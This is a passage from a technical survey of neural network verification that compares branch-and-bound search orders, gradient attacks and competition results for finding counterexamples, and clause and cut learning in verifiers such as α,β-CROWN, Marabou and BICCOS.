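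A nearly random descent visits the two halves below each node about equally often, however many open subproblems each half contains. If pruning has left only a few open on one side, the search therefore goes deeper there than breadth-first search would. No experiment has separated this effect from the score's contribution. A direct test would run the same verifier on a large set of false properties, choosing nodes by worst bound, by the full score and by random descent.

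Varying ABONN's weight c is a smaller test of the same question. Setting c to 0, so that the search follows only the score, did slightly better than the default of 0.2 on one of the three networks and worse on the other two. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that the score is a good guide but some exploration helps on average.

### The machines and the problems

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than the comparison with the queue, because α,β-CROWN is designed to run on a graphics processor and both teams list only an eight-core processor with 16 GB of memory. A graphics processor might not have closed the gap, since using one barely reduced *Beta-CROWN*'s timeouts on a network with as many ReLUs as Oliva's base CIFAR-10 network. But the results don't show that Oliva would beat α,β-CROWN running on a graphics processor.

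The score would also matter less on a graphics processor that handles subproblems in batches. A tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes never has more than 500 open subproblems, so they would all fit into a single batch of 1,024 and their order would make no difference. ABONN and Oliva split one subproblem at a time, so they can use the score from the first split onwards.

How Zhang and colleagues chose their problems also matters. For each image, they looked for an ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, at which first-come-first-served search had to split. They searched between 0 and 16/255, starting at 8/255. If the search found a counterexample without splitting, they tried a smaller ε, and if it proved the property without splitting, they tried a larger one. They kept the first value that required splitting. Fukuda and colleagues also used the tree sizes of first-come-first-served search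 to show that their problems were neither too easy nor too hard.

Some such filter is necessary, since search order can't matter in a tree with one node. But this one calibrates difficulty to a single verifier's bounds. α,β-CROWN computes different bounds, so a problem that is suitably hard for the baseline may be trivial or intractable for it. The procedure also doesn't control how many of the chosen properties are false, and a search order aimed at counterexamples helps most when many are.

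The problems are not independent either. The 173 problems on the base CIFAR-10 network came from only 53 images, so an image where Oliva does unusually well can count several times.

### The 2026 retest and later work

A later experiment, by a team of four that included three people who had worked on Oliva, shows how much the choice of problems can matter. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, 100 for each of five networks with the same names as in the Oliva experiments. They used an eight-core machine with 32 GB of memory and again allowed 1,000 seconds.

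Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7. Oliva found more on every network, including 10 to 0 on the base CIFAR-10 network, 8 to 0 on the deep one and 9 to 1 on the wide one. But α,β-CROWN solved more problems overall, 371 to 328, because it proved many more true properties.

In the earlier experiments, greedy Oliva had solved 539 problems and α,β-CROWN 307, so the overall ranking reversed, likely because the mix of problems differed. On the base CIFAR-10 network, greedy Oliva had previously solved 112 more problems than first-come-first-served search. If order helps mainly with false properties, most of those 112 must have been false. In the 2026 test, only 10 of the 79 problems that Oliva solved on that network were false. Oliva led in finding counterexamples in both sets of experiments. Ren and colleagues themselves describe it as a falsifier, a tool that aims to refute unsafe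 properties quickly.

Their own verifier, BMiner, saves work along a path instead of choosing between paths. An ordinary verifier computes a bound after every split until a subproblem closes. BMiner splits several ReLUs at once, testing subproblems 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 levels further down. When it reaches one that closes, it searches backwards for the shallowest one on the path that closes. If that one is 12 levels down, BMiner computes 9 bounds, including one at the starting point, compared with 13 for an ordinary verifier. It then queues the side branches it passed. A second version guesses where the path will close from how fast the bound is rising. Ren and colleagues leave for future work the order in which BMiner explores paths.

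BMiner's jumps rely on the assumption that bounds rise along a path, so Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens in trees produced by α,β-CROWN. Depending on the network, between 96.6% and 99.9% of children had a bound at least as high as their parent's. Drops affected more paths on the four-layer digit network, where only 72.3% of complete paths had none, because a single drop near the root affects every path below it. The counterexample score and the proofs for worst bound first rely on the same assumption, so these figures are relevant to them too.

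Other recent work has improved the choice of split without changing the order in which subproblems are explored. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, went back to a plain queue. Their verifier, SABRE, handles properties that compare a network's outputs on two similar inputs. It splits on which of the two inputs gives a ReLU the larger value, rather than on whether the ReLU is on or off. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, SABRE solved 67 problems that its bounding method could not solve without splitting, while two versions that split on whether a ReLU is on or off solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved only 23, while the other two versions solved 28 and 31.

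A spurious counterexample can also help a verifier choose which ReLU to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between each ReLU's relaxation and its true output at that point. In its example, the upper edge of the relaxation is 0.9z + 1.8 for neuron A and 0.5z + 2 for neuron B. These lines correspond to input ranges of −2 to 18 for A and −4 to 4 for B. A rule that favours wide ranges would therefore split A, but the gap at the spurious counterexample is 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, so the new rule gives priority to B. The rule compares ReLUs within a single subproblem, so a verifier could combine it with any of the search orders described so far.

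## The case for hunting counterexamples outside the tree

All the search orders described so far look for counterexamples by working through subproblems. But a counterexample is a single input, and a program can look for one without computing any bounds. Many verifiers look for counterexamples with an attack, which is a fast search that doesn't try to prove anything, and use the tree mainly to prove true properties. If attacks find nearly every counterexample before the tree search begins, the order of that search matters much less for false properties.

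### One input ends the search

According to Xu and colleagues, branch and bound ends when the global lower bound rises above 0 or the verifier finds a violation in any subproblem. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) adds similar early stops to an algorithm that otherwise runs until its upper and lower bounds nearly meet.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a property, whereas a proof has to cover every subproblem. The worked example illustrates this if we change the property from y > −5 to y > −3.5, which makes the margin 3.5 − a − b. With the same interval bounds and splits, the search runs as follows.

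| Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Root | −3.5 | split on a |
| a off | +0.5 | closed |
| a on | −3.5 | split on b |
| a on, b off | −0.5 | counterexample found, search stops |
| a on, b on | −3.5 | still open |

With a on and b off, the margin is 3.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is lowest at x = (2, 2). The verifier runs the real network there and gets a = 4, b = 0 and y = −4. This is below −3.5, so the property is false. The subproblem "a on, b on" is still open and has a much lower bound, but solving it, or any number of other open subproblems, could not change the answer.

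The disproof doesn't depend on the two splits either, because a verifier that had tested (2, 2) at the start would have finished without building a tree.

### Gradient attacks before the search

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random input in the region, computes how the margin changes with each input value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin:

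x ← clip(x − η · sign(∇m(x))).

Here η is the step size, ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin, and clip moves any value that has left the region back to the nearest limit. The attack succeeds if the margin becomes negative. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a graphics processor can run the attack from many starting points at once.

In the example, an attack that starts at (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.5 reaches (2, 2) in three steps, as the margin falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and then −0.5. An attack that starts at (−1, −1) moves in the opposite direction and ends at (−2, −2), where the margin is 0.5 and no small step lowers it further. Where x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is a constant 3.5, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there doesn't move.

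A random start leads to the counterexample half the time, ends at (−2, −2) about 28% of the time and gets stuck on the flat part about 22%. Attacks therefore restart from many points. Ten independent starts would all fail only about once in a thousand runs here. But if only one start in a million led to a counterexample, a thousand restarts would almost certainly miss it, and the result would look the same as if the property were true.

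### Attacks during the search

A verifier can keep running attacks after the tree search begins. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes one that runs a 40-step PGD attack before branch and bound. During the search, it runs the real network on the input at which the relaxation reaches its lower bound. It also runs another gradient attack repeatedly on each property, with randomly chosen step sizes and momentum (how much of one step carries over into the next), and stops this attack early if success looks unlikely.

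The relaxation's minimiser can be a better guess than a random input because the relaxation accounts for the whole region. In the example, let s = x₁ + x₂. At the root, Ehlers's triangles bound a above by (s + 4)/2 and b by 3(4 − s)/8, so the lowest relaxed margin for a given s is −s/8. This margin falls steadily as s rises to 4, with no flat part and no second low point at (−2, −2). The minimiser is (2, 2), and the verifier finds the counterexample at the root.

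The relaxation's minimiser is often a spurious counterexample, which many verifiers discard before splitting. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presents VeriNet, a verifier that instead runs gradient descent from the spurious counterexample to search locally for a real one. If the real margin at that point is 0.01, a few steps may be enough to make it negative. ABONN and Oliva use the relaxation differently, to decide which subproblem to visit next.

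On networks for handwritten digits, VeriNet was about ten times as fast as the best complete verifiers then available on true properties, and about a thousand times as fast on false ones. VeriNet also had a new splitting rule, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the local search. Still, the much larger speedup on false properties is what one would expect if the local search found counterexamples early.

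*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new entrant, Agate, that runs a simple attack in parallel with branch and bound over the inputs. This avoids having to decide how long to attack before starting a proof, but the attack and the proof search then compete for the same graphics processor.

### Stopping a mixed-integer solver early

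A verifier can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which builds and searches its own tree. A widely used formulation comes from Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake (2019), and α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks. An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output r gets an extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

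These constraints force r to equal z when δ is 1, so the ReLU is on, and to equal 0 when δ is 0, so the ReLU is off. Allowing δ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives back Ehlers's triangle, the relaxation the solver uses for its bounds.

By default, such a solver runs until it has found the minimum and proved it optimal, but Gurobi has two settings that can stop it once the minimum's sign is known. BestObjStop ends the run when the solver finds a solution at or below a given value, and BestBdStop ends it when the global lower bound reaches a given value. Setting BestObjStop just below 0 and BestBdStop just above 0 gives the two stopping conditions of a verifier.

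For y > −3.5, the solver could then stop at (1.9, 1.9), where the margin is −0.3, without reaching (2, 2). For y > −5, it could stop once its lower bound was positive, without establishing that the minimum is 1.

The verifier should still run the solver's input through the real network, because solvers accept values of δ that are only nearly whole. If δ is 0.00001 and u is 100, the constraints allow an "off" ReLU to output 0.001. A slightly negative margin may come entirely from such errors.

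### A tree that guides the attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in a method called BaB-Attack, which uses branch and bound to find counterexamples rather than to prove their absence. Gradient attacks search the input space and can get stuck, as at (−2, −2) in the example. BaB-Attack instead searches over the on/off states of the ReLUs.

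The example shows why this can help. The subproblem with a off contains (−2, −2), the point that traps the gradient attack. The subproblem's lower bound is +0.5, so the search can rule it out. With a on and b off, the margin is linear and its minimum is easy to find.

BaB-Attack explores the tree from the top down with a beam search, which keeps only the most promising subproblems at each level and drops the rest. It computes bounds using fast bound propagation on a graphics processor. Because it drops subproblems without proving them safe, it can't prove a property, but it reaches deep subproblems much sooner than a complete search would.

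BaB-Attack also uses ordinary attacks. It first runs ones that need little compute and keeps their best inputs as a pool of candidates. Even if none of these is a counterexample, their ReLU states suggest where one might be. The method uses these states in two ways, both borrowed from integer programming. Diving fixes many ReLUs at once, which skips most of the intermediate levels of the tree. Large neighbourhood search starts from a candidate's complete set of states, frees some of the ReLUs and searches over combinations of their states.

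In his conference slides on BaB-Attack, Huan Zhang defines the hard test problems as those where no verifier could prove the property and neither PGD, with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, could find a counterexample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack found counterexamples where attacks on the input space had failed. It also succeeded more often, and with less computation, than attacks based on a standard mixed-integer solver. In the slides, Zhang says the solver is slow because it lacks GPU acceleration and doesn't use information from attacks that need little computation. α,β-CROWN has since incorporated BaB-Attack.

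These results prove that strong attacks miss some real counterexamples and that tree search can find them. The results can't show how common such cases are, because the test problems were the ones every other method had left undecided.

### Who finds the counterexamples in competition

In the 2025 annual competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, of which 1,082 (42%) were false properties, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 it solved 3,164, of which 1,182 (37%) were false. More than half of these counterexamples came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers. Without safeNLP, the share of false properties was 29% in 2025 and 25% in 2026.

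These shares reflect benchmark design, not how often networks fail in use. One image benchmark, for example, keeps some false properties, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Another excludes every property that a strong PGD attack can refute.

The competition results don't record whether a tool found a counterexample by attack or in its tree, but a 2026 entrant called SuperSimple provides an indirect test. It runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation, and stops without splitting if both fail. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The lack of a tree therefore reduced its proofs far more than its counterexamples.

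The table compares SuperSimple's counterexamples with those of the most successful tool on each benchmark. It covers the benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple results, except two where no tool found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Most by any tool |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text) | 662 | 662 |
| cora (images) | 126 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 38 | 47 |
| tinyimagenet (images) | 35 | 39 |
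| cifar100 (images) | 33 | 33 |
| malbeware (malware) | 29 | 29 |
| relusplitter (altered networks) | 24 | 24 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 | 6 |
| Four others | 26 | 26 |
| SAT ReLU (synthetic) | 34 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench (synthetic) | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 1,007 | 1,088 |

Of the 81 counterexamples that SuperSimple missed, 61 were in the two synthetic benchmarks. On the other benchmarks it found 973 of 993 (98%), or 311 of 331 (94%) if safeNLP is also excluded. The six misses on power grids are also unsurprising, because that benchmark's designers chose its settings by checking whether simple PGD could find a violation.

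Even the nine ACAS Xu counterexamples that SuperSimple missed may not have required a tree search. α,β-CROWN found three of them among the first 55 queries, taking 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each, while the proofs listed beside them took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that α,β-CROWN found the counterexamples with a better attack, before its main search had got far.

Different attacks miss different counterexamples. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, taking evenly spread samples and then optimising locally. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, it found 42 counterexamples, four more than SuperSimple. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it found 203 of the 662 counterexamples, though the 20-second time limit may also have reduced that number.

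### When a counterexample counts

If two tools disagree, the competition organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if the counterexample is valid. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. In 2026, Agate had 955 wrong answers, including incorrect or missing counterexamples. Its author attributes part of the poor result to a last-minute bug that wrote out invalid inputs.

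Rounding complicates this check. In 2025, the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they published two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of a violation.

The choice of tolerance greatly changed some results. On 50 properties designed to have hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample to every one, while CORA reported 18 proofs. With no tolerance, CORA's proofs earned it 180 points. With the small tolerance, all 18 counted as errors and its score was −2,700. On cifar100, the strict scoring credited the verifier NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 properties, so at least 19 counted as both true and false.

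For 2026, the organisers separated the input from the output. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. They run the network on it with fixed software versions and check the result:

- If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample can't be used against a tool that claimed a proof.

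An input with a margin of 0.00005 can therefore still earn points, even if the property is true. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run also uses rounded numbers. A verifier should continue an attack for a few steps after the margin first turns negative. At (2, 2) in the example, the margin is −0.5, so no rounding error would change its sign.

### The counterexamples that attacks miss

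The main objection to relying on attacks is that they can miss counterexamples, and search order could matter for the rare ones they miss. The SAT ReLU benchmark shows that such cases must exist. It turns logical formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Every input value in a counterexample must be 0 or 1, because a second output of the network rejects anything in between. A fast attack that never missed would also solve all such formulas quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

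Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted hidden counterexamples for *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers everywhere nearby. One part of the training penalised a network unless the wrong label led by at least 0.01 at the chosen point. The other repeatedly attacked the network and trained it to resist the inputs the attacks produced. Of 260 planted counterexamples, they kept the 206 for which neither PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps nor AutoAttack found a violation in the region.

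These counterexamples occupy very small pockets. In one network with 25 inputs, each allowed to vary by ±0.5, a counterexample was on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input. A cube that extends this far in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the input region's volume.

Verifiers with a 100-second limit also missed most of the counterexamples. On the networks with sigmoid units (a smooth alternative to the ReLU), α,β-CROWN found 4 of the 11 when it split inputs, an average of 65% per network, and none when it split on neurons. Both versions belong to the same tool, so the difference probably comes from the tree rather than an initial attack.

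Some later tools did much better on the competition's version of this test. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in 60 problems, while SuperSimple found none. α,β-CROWN's developers also proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool. But Vibecheck, from another university, found 39, so methods stronger than simple PGD can find many counterexamples designed to escape it.

It is harder to tell how common such counterexamples are in networks not trained to hide them. They seem rare, since SuperSimple missed 20 outside the synthetic benchmarks, but this count includes only counterexamples that some other tool found. There could be more among the properties that every tool left undecided.

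A benchmark of vision transformers gives a little more evidence. It excludes every property that PGD could refute with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, which leaves 200. No tool found a counterexample to any of these in 2025 or 2026, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them in 2026. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. If those proofs are correct, PGD missed no counterexamples. But in 2023 Marabou also reported proving every property in this benchmark, and its result turned out to be unsound.

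If a good attack misses only a few percent of counterexamples, a search order that finds counterexamples sooner can help with only those few. This affects how to read comparisons of search orders on false properties, including the 2026 retest of Oliva and α,β-CROWN. Running a strong gradient attack on the same problems first would show how many of Oliva's 44 counterexamples needed tree search.

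## Whether the order matters when the property is true

When a property is true, the verifier has to close every subproblem, whatever the order. In the simplest kind of verifier, the order doesn't change which subproblems it visits. But many current verifiers use what they find in one subproblem to prune others, so the order can matter.

### Why every order visits the same tree

Call the list of splits that leads from the root to a subproblem its path. The result rests on two conditions:

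1. Whether the verifier can close a subproblem depends only on that subproblem's path.
2. How the verifier splits a subproblem that it cannot close also depends only on the path.

Every search order visits the same subproblems if both conditions hold, the property is true, and the verifier runs to the end. These are the root and every subproblem whose ancestors the verifier could not close.

To prove this, we define a tree T without reference to any order. The root is in T. If the verifier cannot close a subproblem in T, the two parts that the branching rule splits it into are also in T. These two conditions determine T uniquely.

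Every search visits only subproblems in T, because it starts at the root and creates subproblems only by splitting one that it has visited and could not close. Every search also visits all of T. Suppose one did not, and consider a missed subproblem as close to the root as possible. It is not the root, so it has a parent, which the search visited, could not close and therefore added to the frontier. Since the property is true, the search cannot find a counterexample, so it ends only when the frontier is empty. By then it has split the parent and visited both parts, including the subproblem it was supposed to have missed, which is a contradiction.

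The argument fails for a false property because the search can end while subproblems remain on the frontier. For a true property, it still holds when a child reuses its parent's bound, slopes or multipliers, since the parent lies on the child's path.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) give a similar account of β-CROWN in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Its branches share no information, so the number of leaves is the same in any order, and they conclude that the order does not affect the running time. They do not limit this conclusion to true properties, but it needs that limit.

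The order can still change memory use. In a full tree ten levels deep where only the 1,024 subproblems at the bottom close, every order makes 1,023 splits, but breadth-first search has up to 512 subproblems on its frontier and depth-first search has at most 10. The time per subproblem can also vary a little with the order. According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers such as β-CROWN slightly favour depth-first search because it makes memory access more efficient.

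### Running times on true properties

Oliva's published algorithms meet both conditions, since the bound and the choice of ReLU depend only on the path. This would explain why Oliva was no faster than first-come-first-served search on true properties. It was also no slower, because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, nearly all the time goes into bounding subproblems, so choosing the next one adds little. If the implementation also meets the conditions, then the problem on which greedy Oliva took about fifty times as long as the baseline was almost certainly a false property, where the score led the search into the wrong branch.

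On true properties, ABONN took almost the same time as first-come-first-served search on the two-layer digit network, but was faster on the deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues call this speedup surprising. They infer that ABONN visited fewer subproblems, and suggest that its search order helped the branching rule choose better ReLUs.

This explanation is right only if the second condition fails, meaning that the branching rule chooses different ReLUs for the same subproblem depending on what the verifier visited before. But in ABONN's published algorithm, the choice depends only on the path. The algorithm relies on this, because every descent from the root calls the rule again at each node and uses the result to look up the node's children. An interaction could come only from something in the code that the published algorithm leaves out.

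The evidence is a plot of running times and doesn't include subproblem counts. Running times can differ even when the search trees are identical. Breadth-first search holds more open subproblems in memory, which could slow it down on a machine with 16 GB. A solver may also finish sooner when consecutive linear programs are similar. First-come-first-served search solved only 23 problems on this network, including both true and false properties, so a few unusual runs could change the typical time for true properties.

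The later Oliva experiments make an interaction less likely still. Oliva uses the same score and branching rule, and its tests included a CIFAR-10 network with the same layout and number of ReLUs (6,756). On that network, true properties took about as long as under first-come-first-served search. Counting subproblems under both search orders would settle the question, because different counts for even one true property would prove that one of the conditions had failed.

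### Settings that depend on the rest of the search

Several verifiers break the conditions, some through ordinary settings. Xu and colleagues' verifier uses linear programs, which give a tighter test, once more than 12,000 subproblems are open. Search order therefore affects which subproblems get that test, because the number of open subproblems grows much faster under breadth-first than under depth-first search. BaDNB switches to slower, tighter bounds when recent splits have helped the worst subproblem in the batch too little, so its bounds depend on which subproblems are in the batch.

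Marabou does not meet the second condition. Its default branching rule, pseudo-impact, updates its estimate of each ReLU's effect as the solver works. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dynamic rule. The ReLU that Marabou splits in one subproblem can therefore depend on what happened in others. Fukuda and colleagues suspected this kind of interaction in ABONN, which uses a different branching rule.

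Learning from closed subproblems violates the first condition much more seriously. In the proof, closing a subproblem affects only that subproblem. A verifier that learns also records why the subproblem closed and uses that reason elsewhere in the tree.

### A conflict worked through

A third ReLU added to the earlier two-input example is enough to show the effect. As before, x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2, with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1). The new ReLU is c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is

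m = 5 − a − b + c.

The lowest margin is still +1, at (2, 2), so the property is true. The verifier uses interval bounds for the margin and a linear program to test whether the split constraints contradict each other. Its poor branching rule splits on c first, then a, then b.

Splitting on c leaves the lower bound at −2, because c can be 0 in either half. Within each half, turning a off raises the bound to +2. Turning a on and b off gives +1. With a and b both on, the bound is −2, but no input satisfies the linear program's constraints. The full tree has 11 subproblems: the root, the two halves and four more in each half.

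Suppose the verifier first reaches the infeasible combination in the half where c is on. The path contains three splits, and the constraints are

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

The verifier could record that a, b and c cannot all be on. This is true but doesn't help here, because every subproblem in the other half has c off and so already satisfies the statement. In any tree, the paths to an open subproblem and a closed one set some ReLU to opposite states, so a conflict that lists the closed subproblem's whole path can never exclude anything in the open one. Zhou and colleagues observe this about conflicts taken directly from a search tree.

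The conflict becomes useful once the verifier removes c from it. Adding the second and third constraints gives −1 ≥ 0, a contradiction that doesn't depend on the first constraint. So a and b cannot both be on, whatever the state of c.

The verifier can store this fact as a clause, a logical statement that at least one of a and b is off. In the other half, once the verifier turns a on, the clause implies that b is off. The bound is then +1, and the subproblem closes without a split on b.

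The verifier can also store the fact as a cut, which is a linear inequality added to the relaxation. In the mixed-integer formulation, the variables δa and δb each equal 1 when the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, so the cut is δa + δb ≤ 1. The formulation also requires a ≤ 4δa and b ≤ 3δb, so a/4 + b/3 ≤ 1, and a + b can be at most 4. This raises the lower bound on the margin from −2 to +1 before the verifier splits on a or b.

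The table shows how many subproblems the verifier creates in each case if it learns only from infeasible subproblems and rechecks open ones after it learns something.

| What the verifier records | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Breadth-first, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the whole path | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| The clause on a and b | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| The cut on a and b | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The first row shows the order-invariance result. In the other rows, the count depends on the order even though the property is true. Depth-first search finds the conflict before splitting the other half, so the cut closes that half at once. One-at-a-time breadth-first search has already split the other half on *a* when it finds the conflict. In batches of two, the verifier processes both halves together and finds the same conflict twice in the same round, too late to use it.

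### Clause learning in Planet, NeuralSAT and Marabou

SAT-based verifiers such as Ehlers's Planet and NeuralSAT have used clause learning from the start. If the relaxation has no solution, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out the current combination of ReLU states, then backtracks. Whenever it fixes another ReLU, it uses the known clauses to work out which other states follow.

NeuralSAT's restarts make long conflict clauses more useful. Zhou and colleagues point out that unshortened conflict clauses rarely help unless the verifier builds a different tree, which it does after a restart. If NeuralSAT restarts and no longer splits on c, a clause containing a, b and c can exclude something new. A verifier that keeps to one tree needs to shorten its clauses before they are likely to help.

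Marabou now shortens them with PICID (proof-driven clause learning), a method from 2025. Davis and Wu (2026) explain in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* that PICID starts from the proof that a subproblem is infeasible. By Farkas' lemma, such a proof can be a weighted sum of the constraints. In the worked example, the weights are 1 for a and b and 0 for c. PICID uses the proof to identify the splits that caused the contradiction and leaves the others out of the clause.

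Unlike a cut, a clause has no effect on a subproblem until the verifier has fixed enough of the clause's ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to SAT-based verifiers in general. The table shows the effect on a small scale, with the clause saving two subproblems under depth-first search and the cut saving four.

### Cuts from closed subproblems in BICCOS

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduce, brings such cuts to α,β-CROWN. Suppose the verifier closes a subproblem in which it has fixed some ReLUs on and others off. The cut is

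(sum of δ over the ReLUs that are on) − (sum of δ over the ReLUs that are off) ≤ (number on) − 1.

Only the exact combination of ReLU states in the closed subproblem violates the cut. For example, if ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off in that subproblem, the cut is δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

BICCOS derives cuts from all closed subproblems, including those that close because the lower bound is positive. A cut from one of these can exclude real inputs, but only inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. In the worked example, the subproblem with c on and a off closes with a bound of +2. The bound would be the same without the split on c, so any counterexample must have a on, and BICCOS could add that as a cut.

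BICCOS shortens each conflict as follows:

1. Score every split on the path by how much the lower bound rose when the verifier made it.
2. Keep the splits whose multipliers in the dual bound are positive. Of the rest, drop those with low scores. The experiments set the threshold at the median score.
3. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits. If the subproblem still closes, turn those splits into a cut.
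4. Merge cuts where possible and apply them to all open subproblems.

For example, merging δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 with δ₁ ≤ δ₂ gives δ₁ = 0, because if ReLU 1 were on, ReLU 2 would also have to be on, violating the first constraint.

GCP-CROWN, the existing bounding method, could not handle a cut once a split had fixed a ReLU and so turned one of the cut's variables into a constant. Zhou and colleagues extended the method so that all subproblems can share one list of cuts, whatever their splits, because rewriting the list for every subproblem would have taken too long.

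BICCOS also looks for cuts before the main search begins, by growing several trees from the same root with different splits. A conflict from one tree can exclude part of another even without being shortened, because the trees may have no splits in common. In each of five rounds, BICCOS takes 50 subproblems and splits them in several ways to produce 400 new ones. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often and drops the others.

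During this stage, BICCOS takes the subproblems with the highest lower bounds first, the reverse of worst bound first. Zhou and colleagues say this directs effort to the more promising trees. This order also suits the stage's purpose, because subproblems with high bounds are nearest to closing and only a closed subproblem yields a cut.

BICCOS uses breadth-first order in its main search. Zhou and colleagues argue that cuts are most general when they come from subproblems with few splits, which lie near the root. A conflict between two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all combinations of on/off states, while a conflict among ten rules out fewer than one in a thousand. Shortening a conflict can remove some of its splits, but fewer need removing if the path was already short.

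The basic version of BICCOS, without the extra trees, verified more problems than β-CROWN on all ten sets of problems used to compare them. The table shows results for five of these sets, with the average number of subproblems for problems that needed branch and bound. The first three rows are CIFAR-10 networks.

| Benchmark | Verified, β-CROWN | Verified, BICCOS | Subproblems, β-CROWN | Subproblems, BICCOS |
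|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 1,566 | 26,609 |
| cifar100 | 59.5% | 62.5% | 1,886 | 1,465 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 907 | 903 |

The average number of subproblems fell by 71% on CNN-A-Adv, hardly changed on tinyimagenet, and rose to 17 times the β-CROWN figure on CNN-A-Mix-4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts help less on some models, but a more likely reason for the rise is that BICCOS verified harder problems, with larger trees, on CNN-A-Mix-4. Because the averages cover different sets of problems, they don't measure how much the cuts shrink any one tree.

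The extra trees helped less than Zhou and colleagues claim. Adding them to the basic version raised the share of verified problems on two benchmarks, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on four. On CNN-B-Adv, the extra trees alone raised the share from 52.0% to 52.5%. Zhou and colleagues cite a rise to 54.5% in support of the idea, but that figure comes from a version that can also use cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

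### Lemmas from lookahead

A verifier can also learn facts about ReLUs before a subproblem closes by using lookahead, which tries a split, records what follows from it and then undoes it. Two papers from July 2026 use lookahead in different ways.

Davis and colleagues simulate splits mainly to choose better ones. Near the top of the tree, their method shortlists some unstable ReLUs, simulates splitting on each, two levels deep, and selects the ReLU with the best result. The simulation can also determine the state of another ReLU. Suppose that ReLU's input is at least 0.2 when ReLU r is off and at least 0.1 when r is on. Since r must be either off or on, the input is always at least 0.1, so the ReLU is always on.

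This side benefit was modest in Marabou, which solved the same number of problems with or without it on each of two benchmarks. It reduced the average time from 148 to 115 seconds on the benchmark made up of components of computer systems, but hardly changed the time on the one about patterns of neuron activity.

Davis and colleagues left this feature out of α,β-CROWN. They conclude that fixing states in this way would be unsound because bounds there can become looser after a split, as in the earlier one-ReLU example. That seems too strong, since a looser bound is still valid, and so the weaker of the two bounds holds in both cases. Davis and Wu prove this in the second paper and use such combined bounds in α,β-CROWN.

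Lookahead alone does not make the order matter. The facts it finds at a subproblem depend only on that subproblem's path. If the scores also depend only on the path, so does the choice of split. Both conditions of the proof can therefore still hold.

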